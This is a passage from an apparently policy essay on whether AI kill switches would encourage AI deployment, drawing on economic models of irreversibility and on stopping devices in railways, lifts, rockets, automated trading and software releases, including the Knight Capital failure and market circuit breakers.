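Economists first applied this reasoning to decisions about the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't get the wilderness back after building. The same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

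This result is called the irreversibility effect. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it applies when a project's future benefits are uncertain, the decision can't be undone, and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting. It is then best to hold back, even if waiting has disadvantages. The effect arises even if the decision-maker doesn't dislike risk, because waiting lets them use information that would otherwise come too late.

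The original proofs assumed either that the choice was all or nothing or that benefits rose in direct proportion to investment. Economists later found cases where the effect failed without these assumptions. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect still holds widely and that the real exceptions probably matter little in practice.

A kill switch could weaken this reason for waiting by making AI deployment easier to undo, which is the best theoretical support for the enabling argument. But removing a reason for delay doesn't make a project worthwhile. The Paris road, for example, might have been a poor investment even if the forests could have been restored immediately.

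Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some sectors can return to the old one, but others cannot and continue to suffer damage. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but people become more confident that it won't with each year that passes without one.

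A sector should adopt the new technology when:

extra output per year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

Halving the chance of being stuck therefore halves the expected loss on the right. The effect on timing can be large. In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that a disaster will ever happen, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. It is then best to take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology can also do more damage.

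With everything else equal, the paper's formula gives full adoption after about 34 years if there is a 50% chance that deployment can't be reversed, and after about 22 years if that chance is 10%. Better reversibility would therefore bring full adoption forward by about 12 years.

A kill switch might achieve only part of this. In the model, a sector that isn't stuck returns to the old technology immediately and suffers no damage. But while a developer may be able to switch off a translation system in minutes, a company that has dismissed its translators can't replace them that quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools adopting AI, which might be impossible to reverse even after it became clear that AI was harming students' learning. If one developer shut down its chatbot, students could use another.

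In the model, firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it does. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax that would correct this, which is proportional to the chance that a firm can't stop using the technology after adopting it. Regulators would therefore have less reason to slow down a firm that could reliably stop. This supports the last premise of the enabling argument, provided that regulators can tell which firms could.

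### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the dangers of AI over time, no matter how much they use it. Gans changes this assumption so that a planner discovers harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4. The expected value in the first period is 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2. A planner who considered only that period would not use AI.

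By the end of the first period, however, the planner knows whether AI is harmful. If it is, and the planner can withdraw it, the second period is worth 0. If it is harmless, which has a 70% chance, the second period is worth 1. The expected value of the second period is therefore +0.7, which outweighs the expected loss of 0.2 in the first and brings the total to +0.5. If the planner can't withdraw AI, the second period also has an expected value of −0.2, and the total is −0.4. In this example, deploying AI is worthwhile only if the planner can withdraw it later.

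On this argument, a kill switch removes a reason for delay and also gives the planner a reason to deploy sooner, because deployment provides information that the planner can act on. But the reason to deploy sooner depends on developers needing real use to find the dangers. If they can find them through testing, which Gans calls "lab learning", and adoption is reversible, learning gives the planner no reason to deploy sooner or later. He thinks testing works less well when harm depends on how people respond, for example when a social media algorithm gradually changes their behaviour.

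Gans also assumes that using AI everywhere for one period is certain to reveal any harm, and that the planner can then withdraw it completely. A fault that stayed hidden for years would undermine the first assumption, and downloaded copies would undermine the second. The initial damage must also be small enough to accept. If it were 10 instead of 4, the first period would be worth −2, and the possible benefit in the second period could not make up for that loss.

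Gans's practical advice is more cautious than the reversible case in his model would suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) said that AI would probably have consequences that were hard to reverse, and he recommended small-scale experiments that could reveal harms while the damage could still be limited. A kill switch would be useful in such an experiment, but the experiment's small size would limit the harm even if the switch failed.

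*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through use and as time passes. In its model, a firm can increase or maintain its use of a technology but never reduce it. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than the public if the technology succeeds or suffer less if it fails.

In a model where nobody can withdraw what a firm has already deployed, the regulator provably gets the best worst-case result by limiting how quickly the firm can expand and adjusting the limit as new information arrives. Slow expansion preserves the option of stopping further expansion later. The limit also provides protection that a later halt can't, because a halt wouldn't reverse existing deployment. A reliable kill switch would weaken the case for such a limit because expansion would no longer be permanent. The case for expanding gradually is stronger for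 open-weight models, where the assumption of permanence is fairly realistic.

### Whether fear and trust really govern deployment

These models show what a sensible firm or government would do if it feared lasting harm and trusted a way to stop it, but they aren't evidence that real buyers think this way. Beall predicts that controllable agents will win customers but names no customer that bought one because it was controllable.

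Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Independents and Republicans, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office did not give the question's wording or the sample size in its announcement.

The poll suggests that a mandate would probably be popular, but it provides much less evidence about deployment. Some voters who want a kill switch may already use AI every day without one, and others may avoid AI for reasons a switch wouldn't affect, such as its mistakes or its effect on jobs. The poll also doesn't show whether voters would believe a developer that claimed its switch worked.

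The reasons people give are not always reliable. Poll respondents can favour a safeguard without giving anything up, and some might change their minds if the question mentioned higher prices or sudden interruptions to a service they relied on. Companies' explanations can mislead too. A manager may blame safety for not adopting AI agents because it sounds more responsible than having no budget or no idea what to use them for, while one who has adopted them may praise the kill switch when the decision really depended on price.

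People's actions when they have something to lose are more informative. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. This is good evidence that fear of large losses can hold back a technology. But the losses were legal, and the study did not test whether a safety device would have restored confidence. A kill switch would reduce a developer's legal risk only if courts counted it in the developer's favor.

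The best equivalent for AI might come from insurance. An insurer that charged less for agents with a tested kill switch would be staking its own money on the switch. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time, but a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. A quick shutdown would limit the insurer's total payout.

Schumpeter observed that firms unable to insure against a risk look for other ways to protect their investment, which suggests that a kill switch could matter even more where insurance is unavailable. A company that can't buy affordable cover for its AI agents may need to be able to stop them quickly to limit its losses enough to use them. If cover is cheap, the company may be willing to deploy them without a switch, but people outside the company would still be exposed to the harm.

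## Stopping devices on railways, lifts and rockets

Mark Beall's remark about brakes is a claim about history as well as AI. If stopping devices let technologies grow, industries that adopted one should show signs of it. The railway, lift and rocket industries each adopted one, and Congress later forced American railways to adopt a second.

### The air brake

On early American freight trains, brakemen rode on the moving cars and worked a hand brake on each one. According to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. It let the driver brake every car from the locomotive by sending compressed air down a pipe. But if the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brakes failed.

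*Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) explains how Westinghouse's later, automatic brake reversed the arrangement. Compressed air in the pipe holds the brakes off while the train is moving, and each car carries its own reservoir of air. To stop, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure opens a valve on each car, and air flows from the reservoir into a cylinder that applies the brakes. If the train splits, the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and both halves stop automatically. The keep-alive signal proposed for AI chips relies on the same principle.

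Passenger railways adopted the air brake quickly, although no federal law required it. The change was almost complete by 1877. But in 1889, fewer than 8% of freight cars had automatic air brakes.

Usselman traces much of the difference to the way railways shared freight cars. More than a million were in use by 1889, and a single train could include cars from many companies. A company gained little from buying brakes for its own cars if those cars ran in trains with others that had none. The western railways were an exception, because brakes were worth more on their steep mountain lines and common ownership made it easier for them to act together. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75% to 80% of its freight cars, according to Stanford University's *Chapter 7*. This is good small-scale evidence for the enabling argument, because these companies paid for a stopping device that helped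 them run trains on more dangerous lines.

The brake also worked badly on long freight trains, though it had worked on passenger trains for more than a decade. In 1886 and 1887 a committee of the Master Car-Builders' Association, a railway trade body, tested competing brakes at Burlington, Iowa. Air left the pipe only at the front, so the front cars slowed first and the rear cars ran into them. By late 1887 Westinghouse had widened the pipe and changed the valves so that the brake could stop a long freight train safely. An emergency stop now sent a pressure wave down the train, and each car released air from the pipe into its own brake cylinder.

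Companies began fitting the new equipment after 1888 because it promised higher productivity as well as safety, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Soon afterwards the government published its first railway accident statistics, which showed how dangerous the work was. Congress responded in March 1893 with the Safety Appliance Act (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*). The act required each train to have enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control its speed without hand brakes. It also required automatic couplers, so that workers did not have to step between moving cars to join them.

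Some railway companies had opposed the law by arguing that the devices were unproven. Others said that they were already installing them as fast as they could, which was hard to reconcile with the first argument. The government postponed the original deadline of January 1898 to 1900 because railways in an economic depression could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, today's rail safety regulator.

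### Did the air brake make railways grow?

The United States already had more than 50,000 miles of railway in 1870, when hardly any trains had air brakes. So air brakes can't explain how railways became a large industry, though they may have helped railways grow further.

Even this later contribution seems modest. Calculations suggest that rail charges in 1910 would have been about 3% higher with hand brakes and the old couplers. Replacing iron rails with steel saved about six times as much. Air brakes allowed higher speeds, but freight cars spent most of their time standing in yards, and average freight speeds hardly changed between about 1890 and 1910. Trains became much heavier, but this began before most freight trains had air brakes, and companies could also control heavier trains by employing more brakemen.

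Usselman accepts that such calculations may be right in hindsight, but denies that they explain why railways waited. Managers argued at length about the value of higher speeds, and he finds that they did not fully understand how the brakes would affect their business. Their delay is therefore weak evidence that they had calculated that brakes were unprofitable.

In 1912 a railway spokesman said that one day with the brakes of twenty years earlier would practically paralyse the country's business. This could be true even if the newer brakes added only a few per cent to productivity. By 1912 the railways had organised their trains and crews around them, so losing them overnight would have caused chaos. If the railways had never had these brakes, they would have organised themselves differently.

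The effect on safety is clearer. Aldrich gives death rates for trainmen, the workers who ran the trains and coupled the cars. His braking figures cover deaths from falls from cars and collisions with overhead obstructions. The third row below is the total minus braking and coupling deaths.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
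| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Everything else | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| Total | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

The new equipment addressed the dangers of braking and coupling. Braking deaths fell by 38% and coupling deaths by 55%. About two-thirds of the fall in braking deaths came before 1895, several years before the law took full effect. Deaths from other causes rose after 1895, possibly because the depression had reduced traffic that year, so total deaths fell by only 14% over the whole period.

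The death rate for British trainmen almost halved over the same years, even though most British goods trains still had no continuous brake. Work could therefore become safer without the brake, and some of the American improvement may have had other causes.

Without the 1893 Act, American freight railways would probably have adopted air brakes later and less evenly. Many European railways, which had no such requirement for freight, took far longer. Usselman stresses that most American companies equipped their freight trains only after finding ways to coordinate technical changes across the industry. The Act's deadline helped them coordinate because it applied to every company, so each could expect the others' cars to have air brakes too.

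### The lift that could not fall

In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a hoist platform above a crowd in New York and had an assistant cut the rope. The platform dropped a few inches and stopped. The rope had been pulling on a spring at the top of the platform, and when the tension disappeared, the spring pushed metal catches into toothed rails on either side. Like the automatic air brake, the device engaged unless something held it back, in this case the tension in the rope.

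Otis's demonstration bears on the third premise of the enabling argument, that people must believe in the stopping device. Anyone in the crowd could see that the catch worked and that Otis trusted it with his life, whereas a building owner could not have judged it from a drawing.

Three years later his company installed a passenger lift in a five-storey New York shop. No law required the owner to buy one with a safety catch. Tall buildings came decades later. Chicago's ten-storey Home Insurance Building, often called the first skyscraper, opened in 1885. In the meantime, builders had learned to support a building's weight with a metal frame, because thick masonry walls took up too much of the lower floors. They also needed fireproof materials, pumps to raise water, faster lifts, and city land expensive enough to make building upwards worthwhile.

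Otis's catch removed one obstacle among many. It mattered because few tenants would have climbed to a tenth floor every day or trusted their lives to a single rope. Some nineteenth-century lifts had no rope to break because a piston pushed them up from below. But the piston needed a hole about as deep as the height the lift travelled, which made it impractical for very tall buildings. Without any safety catch, cities would probably still have had passenger lifts, but the tallest buildings would have had to wait for another way to make rope lifts safe.

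### Destroying a rocket in flight

A large rocket takes off with hundreds of tonnes of fuel and oxidiser, and if its steering fails it may head for a town. To protect people on the ground, a flight termination system ends the flight while the rocket is still over the sea or empty land. It usually uses explosive charges to split the tanks, although some systems only shut down the engines, and the rocket is lost either way.

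For decades, safety officers at American launch sites tracked each rocket by radar and could send a radio command to destroy it. Every launch needed tracking stations, transmitters and trained crews, and the crews needed time to prepare for the next one. An automated system uses onboard computers instead. Engineers load the boundaries the rocket must stay within before the flight. The computers calculate its position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and set off explosive charges if it crosses those boundaries. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

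Launches from Florida rose from about 20 in 2017 to more than 90 in 2024. Automation helped by reducing the staff and equipment needed on the ground and by allowing launches closer together. The totals can't show how much it helped, because SpaceX also flew a used booster for the first time in March 2017, less than six weeks after its first automated flight. Reuse saves the most expensive part of the rocket, while range services are a small part of the price of a launch. SpaceX also later created its own demand by launching thousands of Starlink satellites. The automated system probably contributed a little to the fall in cost and more to the increase in frequency.

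A better way to stop rockets led directly to permission for flights that officials would otherwise have refused. Launch authorities had long avoided sending rockets south from Florida towards a polar orbit, partly because debris from a failed launch had fallen on Cuba in 1960. On that path a rocket's exhaust could also block radio commands from the ground. The Air Force reopened the route for rockets that could end a failed flight automatically, without a command from the ground, and in August 2020 a Falcon 9 made the first polar launch from Florida in about half a century.

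A failed stop can also cause delay. SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first flight, on 20 April 2023. The termination system fired its charges, but the rocket held together for about 40 seconds before breaking up. In that time, a rocket closer to land could have travelled a long way towards people. SpaceX had to strengthen the system and prove that it worked, and Starship did not fly again until 18 November.

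The termination system was only one reason for those seven months. The engines had wrecked the launch pad, the rocket had suffered leaks and fires, and the Federal Aviation Administration listed 63 corrective actions before it would allow another flight. SpaceX would have needed months for repairs even if the termination system had worked perfectly. But the regulator would not have let the company fly again with a doubtful termination system, even after the pad was rebuilt.

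American law generally requires a flight termination system for launching a large rocket near people, but rocketry could have developed without explosive charges. Soviet rockets launched from the empty steppe of Kazakhstan and generally relied on shutting down their engines and falling on uninhabited land. An American company without a termination system would have needed a launch site just as remote, or a government willing to accept more danger to the public.

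### The device that railways did not want

Positive train control (PTC) stops a train when its driver fails to. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes a computer on the locomotive that continuously calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed and weight and the slope and curve of the track. If the train is about to break a speed limit or enter track where it isn't allowed, the computer warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the computer applies the brakes and can apply them harder if necessary. The driver cannot release them until the train has stopped.

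The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, called for automatic train-stopping systems such as positive train control (PTC) for more than 50 years. NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, the first in Connecticut in 1969. Some railways installed versions voluntarily, but the Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control* quotes the regulator as saying that "prohibitive capital costs" prevented wider use.

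In September 2008 a commuter train collided head-on with a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been texting (Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety*). A month later Congress required positive train control (PTC) on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous gases.

The regulator itself expected costs of $13.2 billion over 20 years and benefits of $674 million, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office. That is a ratio of 19.6 to 1 with future sums discounted by 3% a year, and the ratio rises to 21.7 to 1 at 7%. The often-repeated figure of 20 to 1 is a fair summary of this official forecast.

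Whether the forecast was right depended on business benefits, such as more efficient use of trains. A study for the Chlorine Institute, which represents chemical companies, found that the regulator "vastly understates" PTC's benefits (Progressive Railroading, 2010). A month earlier, the railways' trade association had filed a study predicting no substantial business benefits (Progressive Railroading, 2010). Both sides had money at stake, since the chemical companies feared that railways would pass the cost on to them. But if the railways had expected PTC to make them money, they would have had less reason to resist it.

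The railroads were not ready to run positive train control (PTC) by the first deadline, at the end of 2015. Several companies warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic gases on lines without it rather than break the law, so a safety mandate came close to halting services that had run for decades. Congress extended the deadline twice, according to NASA's *Positive Train Control Study* (2021). PTC was running on all 57,536 required miles two days before the final deadline of 31 December 2020, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

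Collisions are now rare, but most of the improvement came before positive train control (PTC). Railways had 244 mainline collisions in 1975, 79 in 2005 and 19 in 2015, according to DiVito (2021), in *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation*. There were four in 2020. Ron Batory, then head of the regulator, credited much of the earlier fall to better training and more disciplined operations. The last fatal accidents that PTC would have prevented happened in 2018, before the system was complete.

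PTC may still be worthwhile despite these figures. Its main purpose is to prevent rare disasters, and a few years without another Chatsworth are too few to show how many it has prevented. Rad and colleagues compared accidents from 2018 to 2022 and found that human error caused a smaller share where PTC was operating, but they said that a full evaluation would need more work. Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* points out that the system does not address trespassing or road-crossing accidents, which account for most railway deaths.

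PTC also causes some false stops. A train whose PTC fails to start generally cannot leave, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed relaxing this rule when a fault affects many trains. In 2023, such failures affected about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains. The agency estimated that letting these trains run would be worth only about $434,000 a year, far less than PTC cost to install.

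There is little sign that PTC helped railways grow. Railways added it on top of the existing signals, which still control how trains share the track, so it did not by itself make room for more trains. Without the law, some railways would probably have kept installing it where it suited them, and most would have spent the money on something else.

### Why success stories are weak evidence

Anyone who checks Beall's claim about "every transformative technology" by looking for stopping devices in successful industries will nearly always find some. But growth can lead to safety devices as easily as the reverse. As railways carried more freight, more workers died, which gave unions and legislators a reason to demand better brakes. A list of successful industries also leaves out technologies that had good stopping devices and failed for other reasons.

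Car brakes are also a misleading comparison because drivers use them on every journey, so better brakes can make every journey faster. The air brake was also used every day, and only its response to a train breaking apart was an emergency measure. Otis's catch, a rocket's explosive charges and PTC do nothing on a normal trip. They can increase use only by making people more willing to allow it, as when a tenant agrees to ride in a lift or an official approves a launch. A full shutdown of an AI model belongs with these emergency devices, although slowing a system or suspending one account may be closer to ordinary braking.

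The reopened polar route is better evidence than the growth in total launches because officials had been refusing permission and granted it because of the new device. PTC didn't lead to any such permission, since trains were already running on the lines where Congress required it. Similarly, a law requiring kill switches for chatbots that people already use probably wouldn't increase their use. But a tested kill switch could lead a hospital or electricity company to accept an AI agent it currently refuses to use, much as automated termination led officials to reopen the polar route, provided that the real reason for the refusal is fear of being unable to stop the agent.

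## Kill switches in automated trading and online software

Trading programs and online services resemble AI agents more closely than trains or rockets do. They act faster than people can follow, often with nobody watching, and their owners change them constantly. For years, laws have also required trading firms to keep their software under control, so their record offers some evidence about the effects of a shutdown mandate.

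### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs traded out of control for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the sequence of events in detail.

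The program took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The setting activated the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

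From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began filling customers' orders over and over. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 orders.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

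Engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg and began using it too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and short positions of another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute. The loss nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and a rival, Getco, helped rescue it and later merged with it, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013).

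Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. But the program that failed had no such stop, and staff had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to diagnose the problem first. OpenAI now allows its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause an agent. At the average rate of Knight's losses, a delay that long would have cost about $300 million.

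### What the trading rules require

Knight was already subject to the SEC's Market Access Rule, which was meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and firms had to comply from July 2011, with some requirements following that November. A broker with direct access to exchanges must have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but a limit that automatically blocks further orders does the same job without anyone having to decide to stop trading.

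Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. In its review, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program went wrong. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the agency's first under the rule and less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost.

Knight therefore still lacked a working shutdown capability after a mandate had been in force for a year. This is a good argument for the part of California's recommendations that would make AI developers prove that their shutdown procedures work, since a developer that only listed its controls could make the same mistake as Knight.

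European law is more explicit. *Article 12 Kill functionality* requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses, and to identify which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one button connected to all its systems, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw every order or any chosen group of them.

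Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight by itself, because exchanges were filling millions of its orders and the faulty servers would have replaced any that Knight cancelled. The duty to identify the source of each order might have helped more, since staff could have found the servers and disconnected them.

Exchanges must have a kill switch of their own. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the British regulator's copy of the EU rule, requires an exchange to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. The exchange must also be able to use the switch if it finds erroneous duplicate orders.

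### Whether the rules reduced automated trading

The best evidence comes from *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, a *Management Science* study of the November 2011 American rule requiring brokers to check clients' orders against credit and capital limits before sending them to an exchange. The checks delayed orders slightly, and traders abandoned some strategies that depended on extreme speed.

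Their departure made trading cheaper for everyone else. A dealer who offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price loses money if a faster trader reacts to news before the dealer can change the price. Dealers usually protect themselves by offering worse prices. Once the checks had slowed the fastest traders, dealers could update their prices in time and offer better ones. The study found that the whole benefit went to the people trading with the dealers.

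This partly supports the burden argument, because a safety mandate did drive out some automated trading. But the argument holds only if the mandate did more harm than good, and here the lost activity had been harming other traders. The result also doesn't fully apply to AI kill switches, because the checks slowed every order, whereas an emergency switch need not slow anything until someone uses it.

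Adam Afshar, who ran an AI-based investment firm, told a 2011 conference that the rule could create "a two-tier market" in which brokers traded faster than their customers, according to Markets Media. The finding about lower trading costs doesn't rule this out, because costs could fall on average while some of the brokers' customers lost business.

The rule's effect on the total amount of automated trading is harder to identify. Industry estimates put high-frequency trading at about 60% of American share trading in 2009 and about half in 2012. But the decline began before the rule took effect, and calmer markets and stiffer competition could explain much of it. The European kill-switch rule took effect in January 2018 along with many other market reforms, so its own effect is difficult to separate from theirs.

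Automated trading was already a large industry in the United States before the Market Access Rule existed, so it didn't need a mandate to grow. There is also little sign that mandates stopped it.

### Halting a whole market

A firm's kill switch removes only that firm's orders, while everyone else keeps trading. A market-wide trading halt, often called a circuit breaker, stops everyone, including people whose software is working properly. It begins automatically when a share index falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. A market-wide halt is more like shutting down a popular AI model than suspending one account.

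American exchanges introduced these halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. They were meant to give investors time to gather information instead of trading in a panic. Regulators have adjusted the triggers several times since, and other countries have chosen different ones.

| Market | Short halts | Closed for the day | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 15 minutes at 5% | 7% | Both levels on two of four trading days |
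| United States, since 2013 | 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13% | 20% | First level four times in March 2020 |
| South Korea | 20 minutes at 8% and again at 15% | 20% | Ten halts in 2026 by 6 November |

China's halts were the least successful. On 4 January 2016, their first day in use, trading stopped at 1:12 p.m. after the main index fell 5%. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before a 7% fall could lock them in for the rest of the day. The index reached that limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On 7 January the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, and the market closed for the day at around 10:00. It had traded for only 13 minutes, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The government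 suspended the rule that night.

The halts were probably not the main reason for the fall. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, as BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) points out, and investors expected a wave of selling. China's regulator also denied that the halts were the main cause, but admitted that the circuit breaker's "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Shares in Shanghai rose almost 2% the day after the suspension, but this is weak evidence against the halts because the regulator had also extended part of the ban on sales.

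The triggers were too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, notes that the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer. The triggers were also too close together. After a 5% fall, a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do it at once.

### Why people rush to beat a halt

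*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a trading halt. Investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so owning shares is riskier when a halt is likely. Some investors sell early to avoid being trapped. The price must then fall further to attract buyers, which brings the market closer to the halt and gives other investors a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

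The model predicts that as prices approach the trigger, they will swing more, trading will increase and sharp falls will become more likely. The economists tested this on trades from 2013 to 2020 in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that all three patterns appeared, and that the swings grew faster as prices got closer to the trigger. But markets approach a trigger only after something has gone wrong, so fear of the original bad news could produce some of the same patterns.

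Buyers can also rush to buy before a limit stops them. Some markets set a daily price ceiling for each share, above which nobody can trade it. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares that reached their ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling became six times as strong when the whole market was within 3% of a halt.

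The American halts of March 2020 are the main evidence on the other side. As COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a 15-minute halt on each of four days, 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that price swings subsided after trading resumed, and it found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March, for example, the index fell just over 6% without triggering a halt, and on 16 March it fell more than 12% without reaching 13%.

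*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, goes further and reports that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Both studies come from the industry that runs the halts and so has an interest in the answer, though they may still be right.

Four halts in ten days can't settle the question. Three came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came after one second, before most shares in the index had traded. Investors therefore had little time to rush, and no one can observe what prices would have done without the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT and one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that the market showed "no obvious signs" of dysfunction as it approached the triggers and would probably have been fine.

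China and the United States may both fit the model. An investor who expects to lose 15 minutes of trading has less reason to panic than one who expects to lose the rest of the day. South Korea's experience also suggests that a market can function with frequent halts if the first ones are short. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a 20-minute pause followed by a 10-minute auction to set a new price. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports the tenth such halt of the year, after investors worried that the US midterm results would slow construction of AI data centres.

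People might also act early if they expected the government to shut down an AI model. Customers could hurry to finish their work or move it elsewhere, and an attacker using the model could speed up. If officials were considering restricting an open-weight model, people could download it before any restrictions took effect. A sudden shutdown would avoid the rush but leave a hospital or bank that used the model no time to prepare.

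Chen's full spiral is less likely with AI, because selling shares pushes the index closer to its trigger, whereas customers who leave an AI service don't make its fault worse. But the Chinese case still matters when designing a graduated response. If the first small restriction convinced everyone that a long shutdown would follow, it could cause much of the disruption it was meant to prevent.

### Software that its owner can take back

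Online companies face a milder version of Knight's problem every day because some of the new code they release contains mistakes. They use three main techniques to limit the damage.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for errors and then gradually releases it to everyone else. A feature switch lets engineers install new code without activating it. They can turn it on later with a setting, and turn it off again in seconds without reinstalling anything. In a rollback, they replace a faulty version with an earlier one.

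Knight used a staged release, a feature switch and a rollback, and all three failed. The staged release didn't expose the fault because the new code had no customer orders to process until 1 August. The switch then activated the wrong code on one server, and the attempted rollback restored that code on the other seven. Companies need to test these techniques as carefully as the software they are meant to protect.

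On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world without a staged release. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update. Many of those that had crashed could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

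### Do teams that release more often fail less?

If a reliable way to undo mistakes lets people move faster, the effect should be visible among software teams. The largest body of research on this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme now run by Google that has surveyed tens of thousands of software workers since 2014. Its surveys cover how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers.

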